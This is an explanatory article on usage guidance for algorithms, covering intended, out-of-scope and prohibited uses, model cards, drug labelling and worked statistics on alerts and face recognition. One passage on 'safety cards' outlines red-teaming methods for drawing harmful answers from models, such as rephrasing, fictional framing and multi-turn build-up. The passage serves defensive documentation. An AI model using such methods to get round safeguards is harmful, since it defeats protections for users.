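# Usage guidelines and restrictions for algorithms: what they should say, and what happens when they are missing

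## What usage guidance for an algorithm is

Usage guidance for an algorithm is any statement by its supplier of what people may, should not or must not use it for, and under what conditions its results hold. "Algorithm" here covers anything from a points-based checklist that a nurse adds up on paper to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which learns from enormous amounts of text to produce text on almost any subject. The supplier is the person or organisation that builds the algorithm and makes it available (EU lawyers write "provider", US lawyers usually "developer"). The deployer is the organisation that uses the algorithm in its own work.

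Suppliers build and test an algorithm for a particular task, group of people and setting, and the test results hold for that combination. For example, an imaginary company sells a model for screening CVs. Its engineers trained the model on past applications for office jobs at British firms, nearly all in English, and found that its rankings agreed well with the choices of experienced recruiters. That result applies to those recruiters' choices among British applicants for office jobs, so a hospital in Warsaw that buys the model to shortlist nurses learns very little from it. The hospital won't notice anything odd, because the model will rank nurses' CVs too and give scores to the same number of decimal places.

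Most deployers, like the hospital, did not build what they use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that a bank that buys a model may never receive the code, data or method it would have had if its own staff had built it. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) complained in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that the documents accompanying machine-learning models, if there were any, said very little about performance, intended uses or pitfalls. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) gives an example, illustrative rather than measured, of how a good model can then go wrong. Engineers train a filter to flag toxic comments on public forums, where it works well. Somebody later installs the same filter in a private messaging app, where the conversations are different and it flags sarcasm and slang between friends.

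### Intended, out-of-scope, prohibited and foreseeable uses

The *intended use* of an algorithm is the task, users, population and setting for which the supplier built and tested it. The CV model's intended use is to rank English-language applications for office jobs in Britain, for a trained recruiter who then reads the CVs. The EU's AI Act uses a similar term, "intended purpose", which the European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines by what the provider has declared in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A supplier can therefore declare a purpose it has never tested, for example by advertising the algorithm for "any job, any country".

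An *out-of-scope use* is one for which the supplier did not build or test the algorithm, whether or not anyone has forbidden it. Shortlisting Polish nurses is out of scope for the CV model. The problem can also arise with individual applicants. A British firm filling an office job will occasionally get a CV from somebody unlike anyone in the test data, such as a person applying for a first civilian job after twenty years in the army. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a guide to complying with the AI Act, includes a question for suppliers about whether the instructions explain how the deployer will find out that a CV comes from a group on which nobody tested the system.

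A use outside an algorithm's stated scope is not necessarily wrong. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug only after the company shows that it is safe and effective for its intended uses (*Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*), but doctors may then prescribe it for something else. Nightingale (2003), in *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, called this practice legal and, with important qualifications, generally accepted by doctors, insurers and even the FDA. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, says "off-label" means only that the product has not been evaluated in that context, often because the manufacturer did not want to pay for another long study. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* gives estimates that 12% to 38% of prescriptions written in doctors' offices are off-label, and warns that a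 ban might hurt the public.

Off-label prescribing is only partly comparable, because a doctor has professional training and can often find published evidence for the new use. A personnel office that tries an English-language CV model on Polish nurses will usually have no studies of that model to consult.

A *prohibited use* is one that a law, a contract or a licence forbids, even if the algorithm does it well. CVs contain graduation dates, so a firm could probably use the CV model to estimate applicants' ages fairly well and reject everyone over fifty. Age-discrimination law would forbid this however accurate the estimates were.

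Suppliers forbid things as well. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* works through a hypothetical in which Microsoft's policy rules out using Copilot, its general assistant, to filter job applications, and someone at a customer's company screens CVs with it anyway. Copilot might do this competently. It would be a prohibited use all the same, though screening CVs is the whole point of the specialised model. (Under EU law the customer could also take on a provider's duties by repurposing the assistant in this way.)

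*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is a use outside the intended one that a supplier could predict from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a supplier may intend its ranking of job applications to help recruiters read them, but a recruiter with six hundred applications and one free afternoon reads the top twenty and rejects the rest unseen. The supplier could have predicted this from how people work when they are busy. The AI Act's definition also includes misuse that results from interaction with other systems, which would cover recruitment software that automatically emails a refusal to everyone below a certain score.

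The labels overlap. Rejecting CVs unread is out of scope for the model, and it is also a prohibited use if the contract requires a person to look at each one. The practice is foreseeable too, so the supplier had reason to warn against it or to design the product to make it harder.

Outsiders find it hard to judge whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, coders had to decide whether each harm came from the use the provider intended or from misuse, and whether any misuse was by a deployer, a user or a third party such as a fraudster. They had to count a system as misused if someone had used it to cause harm, even if it worked exactly as designed. But they were told not to judge foreseeability, because that is a legal question. The supplier's own files may not answer it either, because most organisations do not list misuse scenarios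 systematically, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

### Errors, omissions and misinformation

An *error* is a wrong output. The CV model takes an applicant's twelve years of experience for two and ranks her near the bottom.

An *omission* is a relevant case or fact that the output leaves out. Suppose a recruiter asks a language model to summarise a nurse's CV, and every sentence in the summary is true, but it leaves out her licence to practise. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a guide for designers, has a separate entry for "incomplete output", which includes answers that are technically correct but lack the context a person needs to use them safely. Omissions are probably the hardest of these failures to catch, because the reader has to know what should have been there.

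*Misinformation* is a false statement that someone passes on as true. The summary contains a false claim that the nurse's last employer dismissed her, and the recruiter repeats it to the ward manager. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The OECD's *Risks and Unknowns* treats "hallucinations", the convincing but incorrect outputs of language models, as unintentional. Good prose makes them easier to pass on. *Use and outputs*, from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), cautions firms that responses can seem well developed and credible while presenting opinion as fact or leaving out important details.

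### Why simple scores belong here too

None of this requires machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by hand. Organisations make many decisions with a *heuristic*, a simple rule that stands in for a fuller judgement. A firm might screen CVs with a paper scoresheet that gives two points for a degree and one for each year of experience up to five, and interview anyone who scores at least six. Somebody chose those numbers for a particular kind of job. If another department photocopies the sheet for a different kind of job, it has the same problem as the Warsaw hospital.

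Maghool and Ceravolo give the example of widely used depression questionnaires, which psychologists developed and validated in Western countries, where the typical signs are low mood and talk of sadness. In some East Asian and African cultures, people with depression more often report tiredness and bodily pain. A questionnaire that gives most of its points to mood may miss their depression, even though its arithmetic is always correct.

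Bank regulators have changed which methods their guidance covers. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter passing on national guidance to local banks, defined "model" broadly enough to include methods based entirely on expert judgement, provided their output was a number. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies replaced that guidance with a version that excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It also excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing, though the agencies expect banks to find suitable controls of their own for whatever the guidance does not cover. These exclusions may be a sensible way to limit a bank's paperwork, but they would be a poor way to decide which algorithms need usage guidance, because a photocopied points sheet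 and a chatbot are both easy to start using in a setting where nobody has tested them.

### The documents that carry guidance

Suppliers put usage guidance in several kinds of document, with different writers and readers.

- **Model card.** The developers of a model write this short document and publish it with the model, mainly for engineers and for organisations choosing between models, though Mitchell and colleagues also hoped to reach policymakers and the people whom a model affects. Some AI companies now publish a longer "system card" as well.
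- **Instructions for use.** The provider of an AI system writes these for the deployer, to explain in particular the system's intended purpose and proper use. EU law requires them for high-risk systems, a category that includes CV screening.
- **Acceptable use policy.** A supplier's legal and policy staff write this list of forbidden and conditional uses, usually for a *general-purpose model*, one that can do many tasks and has no single intended use. The readers are customers and the software developers who build products on the model.
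- **Licence.** Whoever owns the rights to a model writes the terms on which others may copy and run it. It matters most for an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and its readers are the people who do so (or their lawyers).
- **Product label.** A manufacturer writes the label under a regulator's rules. For US prescription drugs the main reader is a healthcare practitioner, because the law requires a licensed professional to supervise their use, as RAPS's *Chapter 5*, a guide to American drug labelling, explains.

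The usage guidance for one product can be spread across several documents. The imaginary CV company might publish a model card for engineers, send instructions to recruiters and put its prohibitions in the contract. A recruiter who reads only the instructions would then miss the prohibitions.

### From drug labels to model cards

The product label is by far the oldest of these forms. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. According to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's own history, the Act required drug labels to carry adequate directions for safe use and brought medical devices under federal control. Sellers of worthless remedies could still escape the law by not naming the condition a remedy was supposed to treat. A US court of appeals ended this in 1950, in *Alberty Food Products v. United States*, by ruling that directions for use must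 include the purpose for which the seller offers the drug.

Banking took up the question much later, because it depended on statistical models. The 2011 guidance attributed model risk mainly to fundamental errors in a model and to people using a sound model wrongly or misunderstanding its limits. Banks were therefore expected to begin development with a clear statement of purpose, and to check that a model was still valid when they extended it beyond its original scope. The 2026 revision keeps the central idea that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if someone misapplies it.

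In 2018 and 2019, machine-learning researchers proposed several kinds of documentation, including datasheets for datasets (named after the specification sheets of the electronics industry), nutrition labels, factsheets, data statements and model cards. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, gave the model card a section for out-of-scope uses, inspired by the warning labels on food and toys. One of their two example cards describes a smile detector as "not suitable for emotion detection", because the people who labelled the training photographs judged how the face looked, not what the person felt. The other, for a model that scores the toxicity of comments, rules out fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals. Drug companies have to submit their evidence to a regulator, but model cards came with no such check, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's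 accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

More recently, lists of AI risks have come to include the lack of a stated use. IBM maintains a catalogue called the AI Risk Atlas, and *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) traces its origin to the rapid spread of generative AI. The catalogue includes *Incomplete usage definition risk for AI* as a non-technical risk, under governance. IBM argues that people can use a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model) for many purposes, and that the relevant risks change with the purpose. If nobody has specified how, where and for what people will use the model, it is hard to identify those risks, let alone reduce them.

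IBM gives no real-world case for this entry, although it does for others, such as *Incomplete advice risk for AI*. It labels the risk "specific to generative AI", which seems too narrow given that bank regulators were asking for statements of purpose in 2011. *Scientific Artifacts*, a long table of AI risks from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American research centre, is not limited to generative AI. Its entries include a poorly understood intended use, unknown limits, and a mismatch between a model's design and its actual use. The remedy listed for the mismatch is to document the model's design and purpose well and keep checking that people's use of it still fits.

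## How missing guidance can lead to harm

The argument that missing guidance causes harm has four steps:

1. A supplier measures an algorithm's performance for one use.
2. Other uses can differ in the population, the input, the threshold or the decision that follows, and the algorithm may do worse there.
3. Deployers cannot see the difference unless somebody tells them.
4. If nobody tells them, some will therefore use the algorithm where it fails.

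In *Tutorial*, a short overview of safe machine learning, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) name poor reporting as one of four sources of failure, alongside bad data, changes of environment and faults in the model. They think poor reporting is often the reason people use a model for something other than its intended purpose. This is plausible, but they offer no data for "often", and any step from poor reporting to misuse to failure might not hold.

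Suppliers measure performance for a particular use, and in medicine they do so deliberately. Developers typically train diagnostic models on narrow groups of patients who closely match those they expect to test in practice, according to *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift*. Regulators usually require a company seeking authorisation for a medical device to state which population it is for, and the company should show that the device performs safely in that population (*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*).

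General-purpose models have no single use to test for, so their suppliers report results on benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks that may not resemble what a particular deployer does. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, concludes that a model can pass every benchmark and still do severe harm in a school that has not configured it for the pupils' ages.

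### What changes when the use changes

Some of the clearest examples come from hospitals. Saria and Subbaswamy describe a model that learned to diagnose pneumonia from one hospital's chest X-rays. It did well on that hospital's images but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports a similar drop for a system that reads thyroid ultrasounds. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, was 92%, about as good as a human reader's, but fell to 84% in different hospitals, which is worse than a human's. Patients may differ between hospitals, and so may the images, because hospitals use different scanners and protocols. *From theoretical models to practical deployment* explains that either difference can significantly affect a model's performance.

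Many algorithms produce a score, and it also matters where somebody sets the threshold above which that score counts as an alert or a match. Maghool and Ceravolo imagine a threshold at which 90% of positive results are correct overall but only 70% are correct in a minority group.

A deployer can also shift a threshold without meaning to. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) discusses the risk scores that American judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A supplier might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below a certain figure if the court uses particular cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. But judges follow the recommendations inconsistently, so the cut-offs applied in practice differ from the supplier's, and the guarantee may not hold.

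Using an algorithm for a new decision can make tolerable errors serious, even if the people, the data and the threshold stay the same. Selbst and colleagues point out that when a firm screens CVs, wrongly passing a candidate gives the firm a little extra work, while wrongly rejecting one ends that person's chances. In a criminal court, wrongly flagging a defendant as high-risk can keep that person locked up.

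Selbst and colleagues use the term "portability trap" for the general mistake of moving an algorithm from the social context it was built for to another without understanding that it may be misleading or harmful there. They attribute this mistake partly to programmers' training. Computer scientists admire code that works anywhere and classify machine learning problems by their mathematical form, so predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee all look like the same task.

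One analogy comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that engineers developed in France and that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how people there metered and paid for electricity.

The example of the generators gives reason to doubt that better documents will solve the problem. A supplier can easily state the age range of its test patients, but it would struggle to list every local arrangement that helped its product work, because it probably never noticed most of them. Selbst and colleagues think that even two court jurisdictions may differ too much for one system to serve both.

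### The same alert in two places

A change of population can make an algorithm's results much less reliable, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a hospital's alert for an illness has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of patients with the illness, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it correctly leaves 90% of patients without it unflagged.

A nurse who receives an alert needs a different number, the probability that this patient is ill. Statisticians call it the positive predictive value, or PPV. It depends on the prevalence, which is the share of all patients who are ill. MSD Manuals' *Positive Predictive Value of a Test* gives the formula, here as a fraction instead of a percentage:

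PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

The top line is the share of patients who are ill and trigger the alert. The bottom line adds those who trigger it although they are well. For 1,000 patients in each of two imaginary places, the numbers come out like this:

| | Intensive care, 20% ill | Outpatient clinic, 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 10 |
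| Ill patients flagged | 160 | 8 |
| Healthy patients | 800 | 990 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Alerts that are right | 160 of 240 (67%) | 8 of 107 (7.5%) |

With the same software and settings, two in three alerts are correct in intensive care, but only about one in thirteen is correct in the clinic. A brochure that gave only the sensitivity and specificity would be accurate in both places but would not show this difference. For an alert in the clinic to be as likely to be correct as one in intensive care, the specificity would have to be about 99.6%.

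The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the population changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating them as stable for practical purposes. But Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, find that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have a lower sensitivity and a higher specificity where it is rare. If the clinic's figures were 70% and 95%, about 12% of its alerts would be right, which is more than 7.5% but still far below 67%. The alert would also miss three in ten ill patients instead of two.

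Whether 7.5% is too low depends on how staff respond to an alert. If a nurse retakes the patient's temperature, twelve unnecessary checks for each ill patient found may be worthwhile. But an alert would be a bad reason to start every flagged patient on strong antibiotics.

### One face against a million

Face recognition has a similar problem, caused by the number of comparisons. At a passport gate, the software compares a traveller's face with one photograph. Suppose its false-match rate (FMR), the probability that it declares two different people to be the same, is 1 in 100,000. That sounds very good for a passport gate.

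Then a police force buys the same software to compare a picture of an unknown person with a gallery of a million faces. The expected number of false matches in a single search is 1,000,000 × 1/100,000, or 10. If the person is not in the gallery, the search can still return matches, and all of them will be false.

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US standards institute, gives the probability of at least one false match in a gallery of N faces:

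P = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If the software's false-match rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one false match is about 1% with a gallery of 1,000 faces and 99.995% with a million. Multiplying the gallery size by the false-match rate gives the expected number of false matches, which is 10 for the larger gallery. This product approximates the probability only when it is far below 1. To get back to a 1% chance with a million faces, the police would need a false-match rate of about 1 in 100 million. They could make the threshold stricter, but the software would then miss more genuine matches.

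The formula does not apply to every product. According to NIST, most search algorithms make N separate comparisons, but a significant minority do not, and some keep the false positive rate constant however large the gallery grows. A police force that knows only the one-to-one rate therefore can't work out how the search will perform. It would have to ask the supplier or run its own searches.

### What deployers can find out for themselves

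The argument that missing guidance can lead to harm is weakest where deployers can fill the gap themselves. A hospital with a statistician could do the arithmetic about alerts in a few minutes, if it knew the sensitivity and specificity. Any paediatrician would hesitate over software obviously made for adults. Professional knowledge helps less with facts that only the supplier has, such as which make of scanner produced the training images.

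Deployers can also learn from at least some of the errors. When 99 of 107 alerts are wrong, the clinic's staff will soon notice. At one US hospital, Covid pushed up daily sepsis alerts by 43% while true cases declined, and the hospital had to retire the algorithm. The main danger with visible false alarms is probably that people stop responding to alerts, including the eight that are right.

Missed cases are much harder to notice. The two ill patients whom the alert misses go home from the clinic, and nobody connects their later illness with the missing alert. An employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Missing guidance is therefore likely to do the most harm when an algorithm's typical error is to miss cases.

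A local test can reveal such failures. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, one participant described a model that performed really well for one group and then stopped working for others. But a proper test needs a lot of patients. If 1% of the clinic's patients are ill, it must follow up about 10,000 people to find 100 who are. Even then, an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, as large as the drop in the thyroid system. Big hospitals can manage such a study, but a small clinic or a personnel office usually can't.

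Sometimes the supplier doesn't know about a problem either. Nobody could have warned about the pneumonia model's performance at the other hospital networks before it was tested there. But its developers could have stated that all their images came from one hospital, and a careful buyer could have acted on that information.

Some people will misuse an algorithm whatever guidance they get. For example, a recruiter with six hundred applications and one free afternoon may know that the supplier wants a person to read each CV, and still not read them all.

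The argument therefore applies only to deployers who lack the expertise or the patients to test an algorithm themselves, can't see its errors, and would have followed guidance if they had received it. We would need data to know how many deployers fit that description.

### Four conditions for guidance to work

Guidance prevents a harmful use only if somebody writes it, it reaches the person who decides how to use the algorithm, and that person understands and follows it. The probabilities below are made up to illustrate this, and each is the chance that a condition holds if all those listed above it hold.

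| Condition | Illustrative probability | Studies that measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier writes the guidance | 0.6 | Audits of published models and their documents |
| It reaches the user | 0.5 | Interviews and surveys with deployers |
| The user understands it | 0.7 | Experiments that test comprehension |
| The user follows it | 0.8 | Experiments that record decisions, and observation of real use |

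Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168, so the guidance would work about 17% of the time. If a law made every supplier write guidance and changed nothing else, the figure would rise to 28%. If the existing guidance reached every user instead, it would rise to 34%. Even if all four probabilities were 0.9, guidance would fail about a third of the time.

Filling in the table with results from separate studies would be risky. People who seek out a model card are probably more careful than average, so the share of them who follow it may be a poor estimate of the share among users who receive the same text in a compulsory training course.

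Researchers find it easiest to study what suppliers have written, because the documents are public. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, analysed nearly 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risks. An audit like this can show that a warning exists, but not whether the people using the model, such as hospital staff, have read it.

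Assessors sometimes look at more than the written guidelines. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a four-level scale for how well an organisation deals with inappropriate uses. An organisation that relies on warnings and disclaimers reaches only the second level, "basic". For a higher rating, it needs practical controls, such as restricting access by role or monitoring for common misuses, and must make sure that everyone with access knows which uses are inappropriate.

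Controls of this kind can partly replace guidance. If the CV software won't rank applications in Polish, the recruiter doesn't have to read, understand or agree with guidance on this. But the supplier has to know in advance which uses to block, and a general-purpose model has far too many uses for the supplier to do that.

### Judging a particular case

When an algorithm has done harm outside its intended use, it is tempting to conclude that better guidance would have prevented it. A useful test is to sort the case into one of three groups:

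- **Guidance was absent.** The CV company never told the Warsaw hospital that it had tested only British applications for office jobs.
- **Guidance was unclear, or the product's defaults contradicted it.** The instructions tell recruiters not to reject anyone on the score alone, but the software arrives with automatic refusal emails switched on.
- **Guidance was clear, and the user ignored it.** The instructions and the settings both require a person to read each CV, and the recruiter clicks "reviewed" six hundred times.

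A case supports the claim that missing guidance caused the harm only if the guidance was absent, unclear or contradicted. If a user ignored clear guidance, the remedy is more likely to be enforcement, a change in the product or more staff.

A tool's display can subtly contradict its manual. Maghool and Ceravolo give the example of a risk tool that displays "high risk" in bold red letters without any reasons or confidence levels, which leads users to overreact. The manual might explain on page 40 that "high risk" means a probability of 15%, but users see the red letters instead.

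When harm occurs and guidance was missing, that does not show that guidance would have prevented it. A fraudster who makes a deepfake, a realistic fake video or recording of a real person, would not stop because of a paragraph about intended use. Of the 9,001 AI incidents collected for *Whose Risks Count?*, 43% fall into the category "malicious actors and misuse".

In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) coded the causes of 202 AI privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024, allowing each incident to have several causes. Deliberate abuse of AI tools contributed to 54 incidents (27%), a lack of AI policy to 12 (6%), vague policy information to six (3%) and excessive trust in AI to five (2%).

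The categories for missing or vague guidance account for less than a tenth of the incidents, but what they describe is not quite the same as failing to tell a deployer what an algorithm is for. "Lack of AI policy" mostly meant that social media platforms had no effective rules against fake content, and "vague policy information" included terms of service that left customers unsure how a company would use their data. Hadan and colleagues also caution that their data underrepresent causes known only inside the companies and public bodies involved, which could easily include an unread or missing instruction manual.

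A label can do little to stop people from being misled. In one of their incidents, someone believed a piece of AI-generated content was true even though it was explicitly labeled as satire.

Many real cases won't fit into one group. The severe harms in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* had several kinds of cause, including weak governance, misleading presentation and insufficiently robust models, and in the cases examined closely these acted together. A school might receive vague instructions, leave unsuitable default settings unchanged and ignore the one clear warning it received. An investigator would have to estimate how much each of these contributed, and could reasonably say that missing guidance was part of the cause.

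### What restrictions cost, and who takes the blame

Guidance can also do harm if it forbids too much. The clinic with the 7.5% alerts might find them useful as a prompt for a second look, and a flat ban on use outside intensive care would rule out that use.

*Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* reports a pilot survey in which respondents disagreed about whether professionals should use an AI tool only for its intended purpose. Some thought such a rule might stifle innovation, and one mentioned doctors who prescribe diabetes drugs for weight loss. Others preferred to keep to the intended use because it is the one most likely to have been evaluated. Even those who favored flexibility accepted that other uses were risky, and one participant suggested requiring ethical approval for them.

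Strict limits most affect groups on which suppliers rarely test their products. *Ethical considerations in AI for child health* reports that doctors often prescribe drugs off-label for children because few medicines are licensed for them, and that legal restrictions on trials in children slow the approval of more. It also notes that off-label use brings more uncertainty and a higher risk of side effects. If doctors refused to prescribe anything off-label, many sick children would go without treatment. Similarly, an AI supplier may be honest in labelling a tool "adults only", but a children's hospital must then choose between using a tool not tested on children and going without.

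A more cynical objection is that restrictions mainly protect the supplier. Writing "not for use in children" is much faster and cheaper than testing an algorithm on children. If a doctor uses it on a child anyway and something goes wrong, the supplier can point to the restriction. In the United States, a healthcare provider who harms a patient by using a medical device off-label can be legally responsible, according to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, and some expect the law to treat AI devices much like other approved devices. A supplier's lawyers therefore have a reason to make the list of restrictions as long as possible, even if nobody will read it.

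This objection seems right about blanket disclaimers but weaker against specific statements. "We tested this on 4,000 adults at two hospitals and have no results for children" may protect the supplier just as well, but it also describes the evidence and leaves doctors room for a considered exception. If a supplier labels a product "Not for clinical use" while its sales staff visit hospitals every week, the label doesn't describe the evidence and the visits contradict it. If a patient then comes to harm, the case is one of contradicted guidance, and the supplier should keep its share of the blame.

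## What a usage statement should contain

Several later templates build on the model card. Mitchell and colleagues wanted its "intended use" section to help readers quickly grasp what a model should and should not do and why it was built, and they gave the section three fields.

### Uses, users and limits

Under "primary intended uses", the developers name the task, as broadly or narrowly as they like. The example given is plant recognition, either worldwide or only in the Pacific Northwest. A botanist in Kenya would probably try a model whose card said only "plant recognition", but would look for another one if the card added "in the Pacific Northwest".

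The "primary intended users" might be hobbyists, companies or people who want entertainment. This field is meant to give readers a hint of how well the model handles different kinds of input. For example, the makers of a flower app for hobbyists probably trained it on plenty of blurry phone pictures, while a model for museum botanists may work only on flat, dried specimens.

Under "out-of-scope uses", developers list technology that people might confuse with the model and related settings where people might try to use it. If a better tool exists, developers can recommend it on the card. One sample entry is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). Another limits a model to black-and-white images and refers people with colour images to the same group's colour classifier. A user can check both limits before running anything. But the entry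 about short texts doesn't include a reason, so someone with a text of 95 tokens can't tell whether the model would do slightly worse or fail completely.

Much of what a deployer needs is outside the card's intended-use section. The threshold is under "metrics", the version and contact address are under "model details", and conditions such as poor lighting are under "factors". When Mitchell and colleagues tested the smile detector, it wrongly classed older men as smiling much more often than it did other groups. They conclude in their paper that the model may not suit a diverse audience, but in the intended-use section they say only that it is particularly for younger people. A care home that wanted to pick out cheerful photographs of its residents would have to find this problem in the charts.

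A usage statement should also name the version it covers. The first version of the toxicity model performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but by version 5 its developers had made the results more equal. A card for the first version would therefore mislead people who use the fifth.

### Unsuitable uses and harmful uses

The model card has one field for all the uses a model's developers advise against. BigScience, a project of more than 1,000 volunteer researchers, split this field into out-of-scope uses and misuse for BLOOM, a language model that writes in 46 human languages. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) reprints a shortened version of BLOOM's card. In it, out-of-scope uses are those in which the model could fail a well-intentioned user, such as work in medicine, law or finance, or scoring people for jobs and credit. Misuse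 means deliberate harm, including spam, disinformation and harassment.

The division is useful because the two groups of readers need different things. A hospital manager who learns that BLOOM's output can look factual but be wrong may choose another tool. The word "spam" gives a spammer no new information, but it might remind a company building a product on BLOOM to add a filter.

Lists of intended and out-of-scope uses are hard to keep consistent. The BLOOM card includes summarisation among the intended uses and "creating reliable summaries" among the out-of-scope ones. Both entries can be right, but most people who want a summary need it to be reliable.

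The card also separates direct users, such as students and engineers, from indirect users, who use software that somebody else built on the model. A further group is people whom the model affects although they may never use it, for example because its output mentions them or contributes to a decision about them, such as rejecting their job application. Listing these people helps a deployer think about whom a failure would hurt.

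*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) contains similar questions for people who publish data. Besides naming tasks to avoid, they have to consider whether the way they collected or labelled the data could lead to unfair treatment, and what a future user could do about it. The last question is more useful than a warning alone because answering it means giving users instructions.

However, a good question does not guarantee a good answer. *AMPLIFAI* (2026), a collection of CT scans of liver lesions, restricts its use to personal, non-commercial research. It also states that the FDA has not reviewed the collection for clinical use and that nobody should use it to diagnose patients or identify individuals. *VLRS-Bench* (2026), a test set for models that interpret satellite and aerial images, answers the question about unsuitable tasks with "N/A", but it seems likely that some exist. For example, an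 emergency service choosing software to find flooded houses should probably not rely on the benchmark alone.

Restrictions on data also affect models trained on it. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to check that a model's intended use is compatible with the conditions under which they obtained the data. A company that trained a commercial diagnostic product on the liver scans would fail this check.

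### From the model to the product

Most people use a finished product rather than the model inside it, and the two may have different limits. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes a document for AI services that the provider fills in and customers examine. It is based on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a standard document that manufacturers in many industries use, often voluntarily, to describe where a product came from and which tests it has passed. A factsheet covers purpose, performance, safety, provenance and security, which has no section of its own on the model card.

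The same language model can do very different jobs depending on its prompt, which is the instructions and reference material it is given. *What You Prompt Is What You Get* (Caut, Zenebe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "prompt card" to document prompts. One of its examples is an application that turns statistics about Premier League footballers from the 2017–18 season into written descriptions. The application's stated purpose is educational, and professional scouting is out of scope, partly because the data are old but mainly because the application can do so little. These reasons let an analyst at a football club see that loading this season's statistics would not make it fit for scouting.

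A prompt card also records what the output means. For example, a player described as "below average" is below average for a professional in that league, not compared with the general public. Caut and colleagues want developers to name the exact language model too, since an update can change the results. They show each card inside the application, so users don't have to search a website for it.

### Ancestry and tested failures

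Developers often take an open-weight model, train it further, combine it with another and publish the result. The original documentation may get lost, or stay attached to a model it no longer describes. To deal with this, Chae, Kim and colleagues drew up a template for a "safety card" in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026).

The template has a long section on ancestry, where developers name the model they started from and any other model whose output they used for training, even if they copied none of its parameters. Suppose a firm trains a small medical chatbot on answers from a larger one that often understates a drug's side effects. The small chatbot may do the same. A hospital that knew the ancestry could check for this as soon as somebody reported the fault in the larger model.

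Another section records how the model behaved when testers tried to get harmful answers from it. They might ask directly, rephrase the request, present it as fiction, build up to it over several messages, or use a known trick for getting around safeguards. In a sample entry, the model refuses 95% of direct requests. The developers also give the size of the test set, the date, and whether people or another AI model judged the answers. If testers made 1,000 direct requests, the model failed to refuse 50 of them, and a company building a homework helper for children could decide to add its own filter.

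Developers then list what they did not test, with tick boxes for common gaps such as other languages. The card applies to only one release, and anyone who modifies the model has to update or replace the card. The card also has spaces for a review date and a contact for safety concerns.

All this would help an engineer much more than it would help the Warsaw hospital with its CV model. The template runs to several pages, mostly about harmful requests and how the developers trained the model. It has blank lines for intended and discouraged uses, but no field for the decision the output will inform. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that model card readers are technically capable, which is a fair answer for developers, but a recruiter needs something shorter.

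### What a deployer needs to know

A short statement for deployers can combine the best parts of these templates with the lessons of the failures described earlier. It should help a deployer settle four matters:

- **Whether the supplier's tests cover this use.** The statement needs the task, the intended users, the population in the tests and the limits on input.
- **How to act on the output.** This requires the decision that the output should inform, the threshold, the checks that a person must make and the known failures.
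- **What to avoid.** The supplier should list the uses it advises against, with reasons, and separately those that a law or contract forbids.
- **Whether the statement still holds.** It needs the conditions that end its validity, the version, the date and a contact.

Neither the model card nor the safety card has a separate field for the decision or for human checks, although the example card for the toxicity model rules out fully automated moderation. A usage statement should have a field for each, because the same error can waste a few minutes of a firm's time in one use and keep a defendant in jail for months in another.

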